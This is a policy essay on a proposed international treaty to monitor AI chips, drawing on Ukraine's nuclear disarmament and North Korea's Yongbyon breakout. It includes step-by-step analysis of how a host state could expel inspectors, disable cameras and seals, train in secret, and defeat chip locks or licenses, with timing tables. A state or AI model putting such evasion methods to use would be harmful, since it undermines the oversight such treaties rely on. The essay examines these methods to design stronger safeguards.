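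Soon after independence, Ukrainian officials spent a day with senior missile officers discussing what it would take to keep a nuclear arsenal. The warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most, and many would reach the end of that life before 2000. Ukraine had no test site and no source of tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time. Building what was missing would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government decided to give the weapons up but kept the review quiet, perhaps to protect its bargaining position.

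### From suspension to the last train

The new states had agreed to move tactical weapons out of Ukraine by July 1, 1992. About half had left when President Leonid Kravchuk halted the transfers on March 12, saying Ukraine had no guarantee that Russia was taking the weapons apart. U.S. Secretary of State James Baker suggested publicly that American aid depended on the new states keeping their nuclear commitments.

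Transfers resumed within a month, after Ukraine dropped its demand for international supervision and Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling. In early May, while visiting Washington, Kravchuk told reporters that about half the weapons were still in Ukraine. The next day he said they had all left, except for those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine's president had not known how many nuclear weapons were in the country, and Pifer suggests that either the defense ministry had not kept him informed or Russia had removed the weapons without telling Ukrainian officials.

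Moving the strategic weapons to Russia took four more years. On May 23, 1992, the four states signed the Lisbon Protocol with the United States. It made them parties to the 1991 START I treaty and committed the three smaller ones to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Russia then refused to bring START I into force until all three had joined.

Belarus and Kazakhstan caused little difficulty, but Ukraine's parliament repeatedly claimed ownership of the weapons. Russia objected that a state that owned nuclear weapons could not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. American officials mostly avoided the argument and held that Ukraine was at least entitled to the commercial value of the uranium. In September 1993 Yeltsin and Kravchuk announced a deal, which collapsed almost at once in a dispute over whether Ukraine had promised to hand over "all" its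 warheads. That November, the parliament approved START I on the condition that Ukraine would have to eliminate only 42 percent of the warheads.

The United States then joined the talks directly. On January 14, 1994, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed the Trilateral Statement, which matched shipments of warheads to shipments of reactor fuel. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukraine also promised to send the remaining warheads by June 1, 1996, and Russia promised to pay for the tactical weapons it had already received from Ukraine. The presidents put these two promises in private letters because they were too awkward to publish.

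Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed on the monthly schedules within weeks, and the first 60 warheads left in March. A dispute over debt nearly stopped the final shipment in May 1996, but the last two trains left Ukraine on May 31, one day before the deadline.

### Railcars, fuel and storage

About 1,900 warheads traveled by rail to a dismantling plant in Russia over 27 months, or about 70 a month. Much of the outside help came from the Nunn-Lugar program, named after the two senators who started it in 1991. Congress gave it about $1.5 billion for 1992 to 1996, and it usually supplied equipment and services rather than cash.

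Some of the equipment came late. The program first tried to adapt surplus American railcars, but they did not suit Russian railways. It then spent about two years developing kits to improve Russian cars, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Russia asked for 115 kits without the fire suppression equipment, which was too heavy. Armored blankets to protect warheads in transit began to arrive soon after the last tactical weapons had reached Russia. American analysts thought the aid reduced the risks somewhat but did not make the trains safe by Western standards. Russia later asked for railcars to carry guards and for 600 stronger containers.

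The United States sent Ukraine cranes, all-terrain vehicles, truck batteries, gasoline and diesel after an emergency request. By June 1994 the program had recorded payments of only $30,000 out of the $273 million planned for Ukraine, although some equipment had already arrived. GAO's follow-up report, *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996), nevertheless credits American assistance with enabling Ukraine to return all its warheads by the deadline.

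A shortage of storage could have slowed the work in both Ukraine and Russia. Russian officials worried that bunkers in Ukraine would become overcrowded as crews took warheads off missiles. Russia's atomic energy ministry said it would run out of space for uranium and plutonium from dismantled weapons, but American agencies could not confirm this. The United States agreed to help build a store at Mayak with room for material from about 12,500 weapons. In 1996 planners expected it to open in 1999, three years after the last trains from Ukraine. Russia said it was dismantling 2,000 to 3,000 warheads a year. At that rate, the strategic warheads from all three states would take one to two years to dismantle.

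### What outsiders could check

Other governments could check the destruction of missiles, bombers and silos much more easily than the fate of the warheads. Silos and bombers are large, START I covered them, and the United States paid for much of their destruction in Ukraine. The warheads went into closed Russian plants. Russia refused American help with dismantling them, and GAO noted in 1996 that the Defense Department had no direct knowledge of the dismantling. When American auditors asked to see donated emergency equipment at Russian military sites, Russian officials kept them out and brought the equipment to them. Talks on mutual inspection of warhead stocks had stopped in late 1995.

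The Ukrainian monitors were the main exception. Pifer writes that the Russian military considered their access nearly unprecedented, and that Russian experts did not want Americans present when they discussed how they took warheads apart. Ukraine could therefore check that Russia was dismantling the warheads that had come from Ukraine, while the United States had to rely largely on what the two governments told it.

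Nobody outside Russia had a reliable starting count either. Estimates of tactical weapons in Ukraine ranged from 2,500 to 4,000, and estimates of the whole arsenal ranged from 27,000 (Harahan, for 1991) to 32,000 (De Andreis and Calogero, for mid-1993). The gap between those totals is larger than the number of strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus together. A Soviet general said in 1991 that every warhead had a serial number, which inspectors used to follow it from production to dismantling. But Russia reportedly had no automated inventory five years later, and it never opened its records to foreign inspectors. This was tolerable because Russia was going to remain a nuclear power, so a few hundred uncounted warheads on its territory would have mattered much less than a few left behind in Ukraine.

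### What Ukraine received

| Ukraine wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| Payment for uranium in strategic warheads | Reactor fuel with the same amount of uranium-235, less processing costs |
| Payment for tactical warheads already gone | Russia wrote off $400 million to $520 million of debt |
| Help with destroying missiles, bombers and silos | At least $175 million promised in 1994; $630 million spent by 2004 |
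| Recognition as a successor to the Soviet Union | Equal status in the Lisbon Protocol |
| Security guarantees | Assurances in the Budapest Memorandum |

The $630 million comes from a Wilson Center event summary, which says the destruction took ten years. Ukraine also gained a broader relationship with the West, becoming one of the largest recipients of American aid and signing a partnership with NATO in 1997. Russia gave up little by granting debt relief, because Ukraine's economy was collapsing and the country probably could not have paid.

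The reactor fuel depended on a separate deal. In February 1993 Russia agreed to take 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from its warheads, dilute it, and sell it to the United States as fuel for power plants. Weapons uranium contains about 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that drives a chain reaction, while the fuel contained about 4.4 percent. If the diluting material contains 1.5 percent, each ton of weapons uranium makes

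(90 − 1.5) / (4.4 − 1.5) ≈ 30.5 tons of fuel.

The 500 tons therefore made about 15,000 tons of fuel. The fuel supplied American homes with electricity, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The two governments expected the sale to bring Russia about $12 billion over 20 years.

American officials told Russia that it would have to share the value of this uranium fairly with Ukraine. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start making Ukraine's fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million and deducted that from later payments under the contract. Starting the exchange therefore cost Washington little beyond paying early. By the same formula, the first 100 tons of fuel represented about 3.3 tons of weapons uranium, or 16 kilograms for each of the first 200 warheads.

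### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

Ukraine wanted binding guarantees. American officials refused to sign a treaty that would need Senate approval, and they used the word "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested the kind of commitment the United States makes to NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so the Americans stated for the negotiating record that it meant "assurances".

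On December 5, 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). They reaffirmed commitments to respect Ukraine's borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked in alliance with a nuclear state. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek action by the UN Security Council, where each of them has a veto. The signatories agreed to consult if a question arose about the commitments, but the three countries did not promise to defend Ukraine.

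Ukraine's parliament had asked for more than the Budapest Memorandum provided. Its law on joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty was to take effect only once the nuclear powers gave security guarantees in a legal document, according to OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*. Ukraine treated the memorandum as a treaty and published it among its treaties.

### Success or warning

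Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both in clear breach of the memorandum. When Ukraine called for consultations in 2014, Russia did not attend. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later argued that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the memorandum's first two paragraphs commit Russia to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force.

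Supporters of the 1994 deal can point out that the Soviet collapse produced one nuclear power when it could have produced four. The weapons left on schedule, despite disputes over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. Pifer also says the decision to give them up helped Ukraine's standing before the 1995 conference that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. On this view, Ukraine gave up an aging arsenal that it could not fire alone or afford to maintain.

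Many Ukrainians now see the deal as a warning. Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) calls it a decision that "still haunts Kyiv". In the late 1990s Ukraine also transferred some of its bombers and missiles to Russia, usually in return for debt relief. A Ukrainian intelligence official said in 2022 that Russia was using weapons from these transfers against Ukraine. Some officials in the first Bush administration had wanted Ukraine to keep nuclear arms as protection against a resurgent Russia, but Baker overruled them. Pifer wrote in 2011 that few people in the 1990s saw a risk of major war between the two countries.

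The warning is more persuasive about the assurances than about the weapons. To deter Russia in 2014, Ukraine would have had to take control of the missiles, replace warheads that were past their service life, and do without Western aid, all while Russia tried to stop it. Ukraine may have made the best deal available in 1994. But the next government that receives such a request will know that the assurances didn't protect Ukraine, and will probably ask for more in return.

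### Would the same approach work for chips?

Russia was the natural destination for the warheads because it had built them, knew how to maintain them, and was the only recipient the United States would accept. START I also helped by requiring Russia to cut its own forces, so collecting warheads from its neighbors would not leave it with a larger deployed arsenal than before.

The United States and China are rival candidates to hold the world's AI chips, and neither would send its own to the other for safekeeping, so the MIRI agreement leaves the chips in each country under joint inspection. Ukraine's experience is more relevant to third countries. About 18 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 is outside the United States and China. Sending all of it to the United States would raise the American share from 72 to 90 percent, and China would presumably object unless the transfer came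 with a cap or shared control.

A chip's owner also has more to give up. Ukraine's warheads earned nothing and were expensive to keep, and Ukraine could not launch the missiles on its own authority. An H100 can earn about $24,000 a year in rent, and anyone with electricity and engineers can use it. Under Plan A, exported chips would stop working without regular messages from a rival government, so owning them would not be enough to use them, much as having the missiles was not enough without the launch codes. Today's chips have no such lock. Kravchuk had to win over one parliament, but a government collecting chips would also have to deal with thousands of private owners. If it destroyed the chips, it would have no income like that from the uranium sale to help compensate them.

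The matched shipments of warheads and fuel would carry over best to a chip treaty. Ukraine never had to hand over all its warheads before receiving any fuel, and either side could stop if the other did. A state giving up chips could likewise release them in batches as payments arrived. Security promises can't be delivered in batches, because their value depends on what the other governments do years after the state has given up its last chip. Ukraine kept the fuel, the debt relief and the aid, but Russia could break its promise to respect the border at any time.

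## When a host state seizes the chips on its soil

A government that hosts monitored facilities could also break its promises by seizing the chips inside them. Scher and colleagues want to gather chips partly because other states could then watch and disable them more easily. But consolidation would also make the chips easier to seize. Without a treaty, a government that wanted a million H100-equivalents might have to take them from many owners and find buildings for them, whereas after consolidation they would already be in a few guarded halls with power and cooling.

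A host state might seize its own companies' chips to escape the treaty's limits, or seize chips that belong to another country, as Mongolia could under Plan A. A treaty meant to last for decades has to plan for the possibility that a member will want to leave. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

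### From expelled inspectors to a training run

The table gives rough estimates for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that the government has prepared its software and data in advance and that the site's staff cooperate.

| Step | Time needed | What outsiders would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Expel the inspectors | Hours | The inspectors' reports, or their silence |
| Break seals, cut off cameras and network taps | Minutes to hours | Alarms and lost signals |
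| Stop the permitted work and load training software | Hours to days | Customers losing service |
| Reconnect the chips, if inspectors had removed the fast links | One to two weeks | Perhaps deliveries of cables and switches |
| Train | Hours to months | Steady heat and power use, much as before |

Outsiders would learn within hours that something was wrong, but they might not know what. A host could clear the building with a fire alarm and blame the loss of camera footage on a power failure. Satellites would still show that the building was warm, but a site that trains models looks much like one that serves customers.

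A careful government might also train in secret before openly seizing the chips. Forethought describes a cheater that first compromises the monitoring equipment, then trains in secret and keeps copying the results to other sites. It would openly defend the building only after other states had caught it, when much of the work was already done.

The fourth row shows one way to slow a seizure. The MIRI agreement lets its technical body restrict the links between chips, because training by 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. A host could undo a software limit within hours, but it would have to replace any cables and switches that inspectors had removed. A site of this size might need 300,000 fast cables. If each took five minutes to install, 200 technicians working 12 hours a day would need about ten days. Training methods that need less bandwidth, such as DiLoCo,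 would shorten the delay.

### How much training fits before a response

These training times use the MIRI agreement's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed.

| H100-equivalents seized | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days |
| 500,000 (roughly an average site in the IEA's count of large AI sites) | 34 minutes | 23 days |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 12 days |
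| 5 million (roughly China's stock at the end of 2026) | 3 minutes | 2.3 days |

The times in the last row are too short because they are calculated as if chips scattered across a country could work together as efficiently as chips in one hall.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP would break the treaty, but dozens of models had passed that mark by mid-2025. A state that wanted to get well ahead of existing models would probably need closer to 10^27 FLOP, so other governments would have weeks or months to respond if it had seized only one site. The state could instead train an existing model further, and 100,000 H100-equivalents would exceed the treaty's limit on such training in 17 minutes. If existing models were good enough at AI research, the state could also run them on the seized chips and use what they discovered.

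The MIRI agreement's ordinary procedures would be too slow for most of these cases. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then orders a challenge inspection, the host has another 24 hours to grant access, so six days would pass even if the Council decided instantly. By then, 100,000 H100-equivalents could have completed about 50 banned runs, and a million could be halfway to 10^27 FLOP.

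Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling before they act alone. But the agreement lets states skip the preliminary steps in an emergency, and openly expelling inspectors would presumably count as one. A government with aircraft or missiles ready could then attack within hours, though deciding to attack might take much longer. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites nine days after Israel began bombing them. In nine days, a million H100-equivalents would get three-quarters of the way to 10^27 FLOP.

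Under Plan A, the time available would keep shrinking as the stock of chips grew. Forethought calculates that if the deal collapsed in 2040, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI would run about 600 times faster than in 2030, so a process that would have taken a year would take about 15 hours.

### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent for such a seizure is what happened at North Korea's nuclear center at Yongbyon. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze a small reactor and a plutonium extraction plant there, and the IAEA monitored both. The agency also sealed about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs. The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the United States and its partners decided to stop promised oil deliveries.

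| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 12, 2002 | North Korea announces that it will restart the reactor |
| Late December | It breaks the seals and disables the cameras |
| December 31 | The last inspectors leave |
| January 10, 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| February 12 | The IAEA's board refers the case to the UN Security Council |
| Late February | The reactor is running again |
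| Mid-2003 | By its own account, North Korea finishes extracting the plutonium |
| October 9, 2006 | It tests a nuclear weapon |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea gave one day in 2003. It argued that only a day of the notice period remained because it had announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it was due to take effect. In April 2003, the Security Council expressed concern but took no other action. It first imposed sanctions over the nuclear program in Resolution 1718, after the 2006 nuclear test. Scher and colleagues cite the resolution as evidence that a state can still face penalties after leaving a treaty, but concede that the penalties did not stop North Korea.

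Other governments had plenty of warning. North Korea itself announced the restart, inspectors reported the broken seals, and nearly four years passed before the nuclear test. The United States had considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, but in 2003 it was about to invade Iraq, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. With chips, the whole episode could be much shorter. A million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days, a week less than the 19 days between North Korea's announcement and the inspectors' departure.

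### Twelve months' notice

A state withdrawing from the MIRI agreement would have to move or disable its covered clusters during a 12-month notice period. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require a withdrawing state to hand over anything.

This rule depends on the leaving state's cooperation, and a government that planned to seize its chips and race ahead would give no notice. The rule is more useful for a government that wants to leave because of costs or a quarrel over inspections, because it lets that government leave without the threat of attack. It would work better if the leaving state had to switch off its largest sites on the day it gave notice, which the agreement doesn't clearly require.

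A large country might be unable to get rid of all its chips in a year. At the pace of destruction estimated earlier, the United States would need about 50 sites to destroy its whole stock in that time. It could also send chips abroad, but only into custody that the Executive Council approves, and the draft lets a Council member keep its veto after giving notice that it will leave. A rival could also abuse the process by repeatedly finding reasons not to certify that the departing state had disarmed, which would leave that state under threat of attack.

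### Shutdown switches and licenses

If the technical body required chips with remote shutdown, the Executive Council would control the shutdown. Since the Council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could veto the shutdown of its own chips. The mutual kill switches that Scher and colleagues mention in their notes would avoid this veto, because either country could shut down the other's clusters unilaterally.

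*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that each power would then have to trust its main rival not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from shutting down both countries' chips. Chinese leaders might worry about an unstable American president. One of Plan A's defenders replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose better institutions.

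A kill switch also has a technical weakness. The shutdown command has to reach the chip, and a host could block it by cutting the site's outside connections. With licenses, by contrast, the chip stops unless it keeps receiving fresh approvals, so cutting the connections shuts it down.

The length of the license then determines what a seizing state can do. With a 24-hour license, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete eight runs of 10^24 FLOP but less than 1 percent of a run of 10^27. With a one-hour license, they could not finish one banned run, but any outage longer than an hour would also cut off hospitals and companies that use the site.

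If several states have to approve each license, the number of approvals required can be set too high or too low. With five states, requiring all five to agree would let any one of them shut down the others' chips, while requiring only three would let a seizing state that has a vote keep its chips running with the approval of two others.

A host that holds the chips could also try to break the lock. The earlier estimate of two to five years for strong locks assumes a state that fears being caught, which no longer applies once it has openly expelled inspectors. Its engineers could then take thousands of chips apart to look for a weakness. Locks would probably only delay such a state, but even a few months would give other governments valuable time to negotiate or prepare an attack.

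### Chips in other countries

Under Plan A, each owner would have to trust a foreign host (Mongolia or Canada) as well as its rival. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats these hosts as convenient locations rather than sovereign states with their own interests. They could demand money, technology or military protection in exchange for staying neutral. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments can also use their own laws to obtain data or change how a site operates, and that owners could not easily escape this pressure because moving would be too expensive.

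Mongolia on its own would gain little by seizing American chips, because the chips would stop working without messages from China. China is a more serious risk because it borders Mongolia, so its troops might be able to capture the chips instead of destroying them, and it would already be sending the messages that keep them running. The United States could do the same to Chinese chips in Canada. To prevent this, each chip would also need its owner's approval to keep running.

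The owner might also use force. Forethought suggests that an owner that broke the deal could fly in troops to protect its data centers, and proposes barring each owner's forces from the host country and the area around it. A third AI power would complicate the plan. If Europe had some sites within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States could not destroy all of Europe's chips without China's help, so Europe and China could break the deal together.

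Spreading chips among sites helps only if the sites are in different countries. If a million H100-equivalents were split evenly among ten countries, a country that seized the chips on its soil would need 117 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP, compared with 12 days if it held all million. Ten sites in one country offer much less protection, since the police could occupy all of them on the same morning. More sites would also need more inspectors, which is why the MIRI agreement favors merging them.

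### Known sites as targets

The best argument against worrying about seizure is that seized chips would be easy to attack. Scher and colleagues think a credible threat to disable gathered chips would discourage a breakout. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that data centers for advanced AI draw hundreds of megawatts at fixed, known addresses. Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* describes a theory of deterrence based on this weakness, which Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction." Under this theory, rivals would answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers.

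On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the buildings, interrupted the power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. An attacker can disable a large cluster without hitting the chips, because the cluster can't run without its transformers or cooling, and new transformers take two to three years to arrive. But chips that survived would still be dangerous. A hundred thousand H100s fit in about 240 trucks, so the host could move them to a hidden location after an attack.

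Deterrence also requires the host to believe the threat. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* says the approach's value depends on how credible the threat of sabotage is. Yongbyon was a known site within reach of American bombers, and North Korea restarted it anyway. Israel or the United States has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat would therefore be most credible against small hosts and least credible against the United States and China, which have most of the chips.

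An attack on either of those two could lead to a much larger war. Under the MIRI agreement, members should not retaliate against a justified strike, and the attacker must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping. A government that had just expelled inspectors would probably retaliate anyway. The Council reviews each attack afterward, but either Council member could presumably veto a finding against itself, so it could use a false accusation as a pretext to cripple a rival's economy.

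False alarms would be another danger. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the evidence of a dangerous AI project to the verdict of experts who notoriously disagree. Expelling inspectors would be a clearer signal than a suspicious workload, though a host could still call the expulsion a temporary safety measure.

To keep governments from hesitating too long after a violation, Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat of bombing more credible, but a hacked sensor could then start a war. It would be safer to automate only steps that governments can reverse, such as letting licenses expire, and to leave any decision to bomb to people.

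Even a successful strike could leave other states knowing less than before. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, in which American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 because it had obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them back in for almost four years.

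## Whether the United States, China and others would agree

Neither the United States nor China has offered to put its AI chips under foreign inspection. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop building toward it, but expected that leaders who understood the danger would act. Even a worried government would compare its prospects with and without a treaty, and the two countries start from very unequal positions.

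### What the United States would gain and lose

By the earlier estimates, the United States will have about 37 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China about 5 million. Without a treaty, American companies can use that advantage to train larger models. Under the MIRI agreement, no training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP, which 400 H100s could complete in about a month, so the extra chips would mostly let Americans run existing models for more people. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

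In return, the United States would get some assurance that nobody else was building superintelligence. The value of that assurance depends on how secure the American lead is. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a country expecting its lead to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring, while a country that is behind may welcome it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believes this has little motive to sign.

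Others doubt that the American lead is so secure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power, and that the next advances in AI testing and safety might come from China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. By contrast, mtslive, in *America First*, asserts that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow down without China. If it could, the American government might slow its companies for a while without letting Chinese inspectors into American facilities.

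### What China would gain and lose

The agreement would stop American companies from using their extra chips to pull further ahead in training. It would also give China one of the two seats on the Executive Council, with a veto. But China would have to admit American inspectors to its data centers and give the United States a list of where Chinese chips are. China has accepted hundreds of inspections of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not reject foreign inspectors on principle. Those inspections last a few days, though, and rarely involve anything as valuable as the country's best AI systems.

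China might object even more to being left with far fewer chips than the United States. If the Council capped chip production at roughly the replacement rate, the American stock would stay about seven times as large as China's. This gap would matter a great deal if the agreement collapsed, but little while everyone complied, since either country could easily do the largest permitted training run.

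China has long refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is another discouraging precedent. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States or Britain. Japan accepted the ratio partly because the other two promised not to fortify most of their western Pacific islands, but many Japanese officers resented it, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

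China could ask for equal stocks instead. To come down to 5 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have to remove 32 million, or 86 percent of its stock. Destroying them would cost their owners $420 billion to $510 billion by the earlier estimates. Storing them would be cheaper, but China would have to trust that they stayed in storage. A compromise might let China's stock grow under inspection while the American stock stayed level, though American negotiators would struggle to defend that at home.

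### Taiwan, the Gulf, Europe and smaller owners

Taiwan's position is the most unusual because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. A production cap would cost Taiwan income and weaken one of other countries' reasons for defending it. Inspectors would also need access to its factories, although most governments, including that of the United States, do not formally recognize Taiwan as a state. The IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear plants offer a workable precedent. They take place under an arrangement that involves the United States, and China has tolerated this for decades.

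Taiwan would also worry that the United States might trade away support for it to get a deal with China. President Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", and in September a White House review was holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Heritage urges Trump not to use such decisions as leverage with Beijing. China has also linked arms control to Taiwan, suspending arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over weapons sales to the island.

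The Gulf states want to become large hosts of AI, so a cap would hurt their plans more than their present business. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the United Arab Emirates and the United States as the most competitive places to build data centers, mainly because projects there finish quickly. But Gulf governments need American export licenses for the best chips, so Washington could make joining the agreement a condition of supply. Gulf governments might also ask to host monitored facilities for other countries.

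Europe has much less hardware to give up. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find that all its major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to hold less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana. Europe could gain safety with little sacrifice, but a freeze would leave it dependent on American and Chinese systems, and the MIRI agreement gives it no initial seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues expect the Council might later add states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, home of ASML, would have a strong claim to a seat on that basis.

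Many other countries own few chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found no major publicly known concentrations in Australia, Italy or South Korea, although South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues think nearly all states would follow the United States and China, either for security benefits and access to permitted AI or under pressure from sanctions. Access is probably the better inducement, because governments may put little trust in security promises after Russia invaded Ukraine despite pledging to respect its borders. China can also offer access to its own AI. At a Shanghai conference in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

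### The diplomacy of 2026

Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November. After their September summit in Washington, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) listed an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The list mentions no inspections, declarations of chips or limits on training. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Analysts told CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the summit left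 Taiwan and technology competition unresolved.

Bessent said before the November meeting in Shenzhen that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to technical cooperation, but a country can share how it tests models without opening its data centers to inspection.

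The Shenzhen talks produced little that inspectors could use. Trump said afterward that the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Checking compliance would be harder than counting chips, since inspectors would have to see how each army makes its decisions.

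Three days before the leaders met, the U.S. Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The United States is still trying to widen the gap between its access to these chips and China's, which a treaty might have to freeze or close.

Company leaders have gone further than the American president. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies proposed a slowdown (Atlantic Council, *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic then briefed the UN Security Council. According to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), they and another executive asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. None of those requests would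 require companies to give up chips. A slowdown could still help prepare for a treaty if companies let outsiders audit how they divide their computing power, because the auditors would practice reading the records a treaty would rely on.

In the same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The declaration shows a treaty might find supporters quickly, but Finland and Norway hold very few of the AI chips.

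### Chinese officials and scholars

Xi's public language is consistently more welcoming than Trump's. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the technology's misuse. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a research center at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

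Chinese state media and commentators have been more suspicious. Asia Times reported that, before the September summit, they argued that Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was gaining the advantage. They also predicted that further chip controls would push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. If China's leaders share these views, they might prefer to delay negotiations until China has more of its own chips.

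A country that is behind in AI gives up little by making statements about human control, because a slowdown would mostly restrain its rival. An offer to open one Chinese data center to American inspectors would be much stronger evidence that China is interested in an agreement.

### American opinion and the new Congress

In a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76 percent said too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

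The poll suggests that a president who wanted a chip treaty could present it to voters of both parties as a way to keep AI under control. Only 31 percent of respondents approved of how Trump was handling AI. But the poll doesn't show that Americans would support such a treaty. The published results cover the speed of AI development and the government's priorities, not foreign inspectors or several hundred billion dollars in compensation, and support for a general aim often falls once people hear the cost.

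Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Data centers had become a prominent issue in several races. According to the newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but industry-funded campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. Those results may make members of Congress less afraid of the industry. Bills such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto, and a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, has resisted slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage.

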